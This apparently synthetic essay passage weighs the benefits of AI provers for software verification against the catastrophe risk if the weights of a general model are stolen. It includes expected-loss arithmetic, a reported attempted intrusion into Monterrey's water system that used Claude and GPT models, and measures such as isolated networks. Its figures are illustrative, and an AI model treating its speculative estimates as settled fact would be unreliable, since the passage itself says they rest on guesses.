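Proofs about programs don't reduce every loss that a stolen general model could cause. A thief might use it to attack the mathematics of a cipher or to get help with a weapon. Suppose a theft that gives the thief a new ability also adds a loss of this kind equal to $A$. With $q$ at 0.5, the break-even share in the simple model then rises from 37.5 to about 47 percent. A prover that was useful only for proofs about programs would avoid this extra loss, but the strongest provers are now general models.

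Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose that yearly losses are $100 billion, proofs remove half of them, and $k$ is 0.6. The benefit is $50 billion a year and the expected cost is $30 billion, for a net gain of $20 billion. The chance that a theft happens and gives the thief a new ability is 0.15. If such a theft brought a yearly chance of about 1 in 375 of a $50 trillion catastrophe, it would cancel the gain. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, so a favourable result may depend on little more than a guess.

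Proofs could also prevent catastrophes, for instance by making it harder for attackers to take over a power grid. Galois reports that attackers have already used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico, home to more than five million people. If such attacks will happen whether or not a prover is stolen, leaving infrastructure unverified also risks disaster.

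Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument where one successful attack could kill many people and no proof could stop it, as with a new pathogen. The developer then has reason to remove as much biological knowledge as it can from the prover and to protect the weights even at great expense. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is stronger when the target is software that engineers can specify, repair and replace. A general prover raises both issues, because the same weights that can verify the power grid's software may also help someone make a pathogen.

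A developer can also build a prover without giving everyone access. It can keep the prover on an isolated network, use it first on widely used components, and measure how many users have installed the repairs before letting more people use it. If installations lag far behind the repairs, wider access would mainly raise the chance of theft or misuse, and the developer would do more good by paying for engineers to install the repairs it already has.
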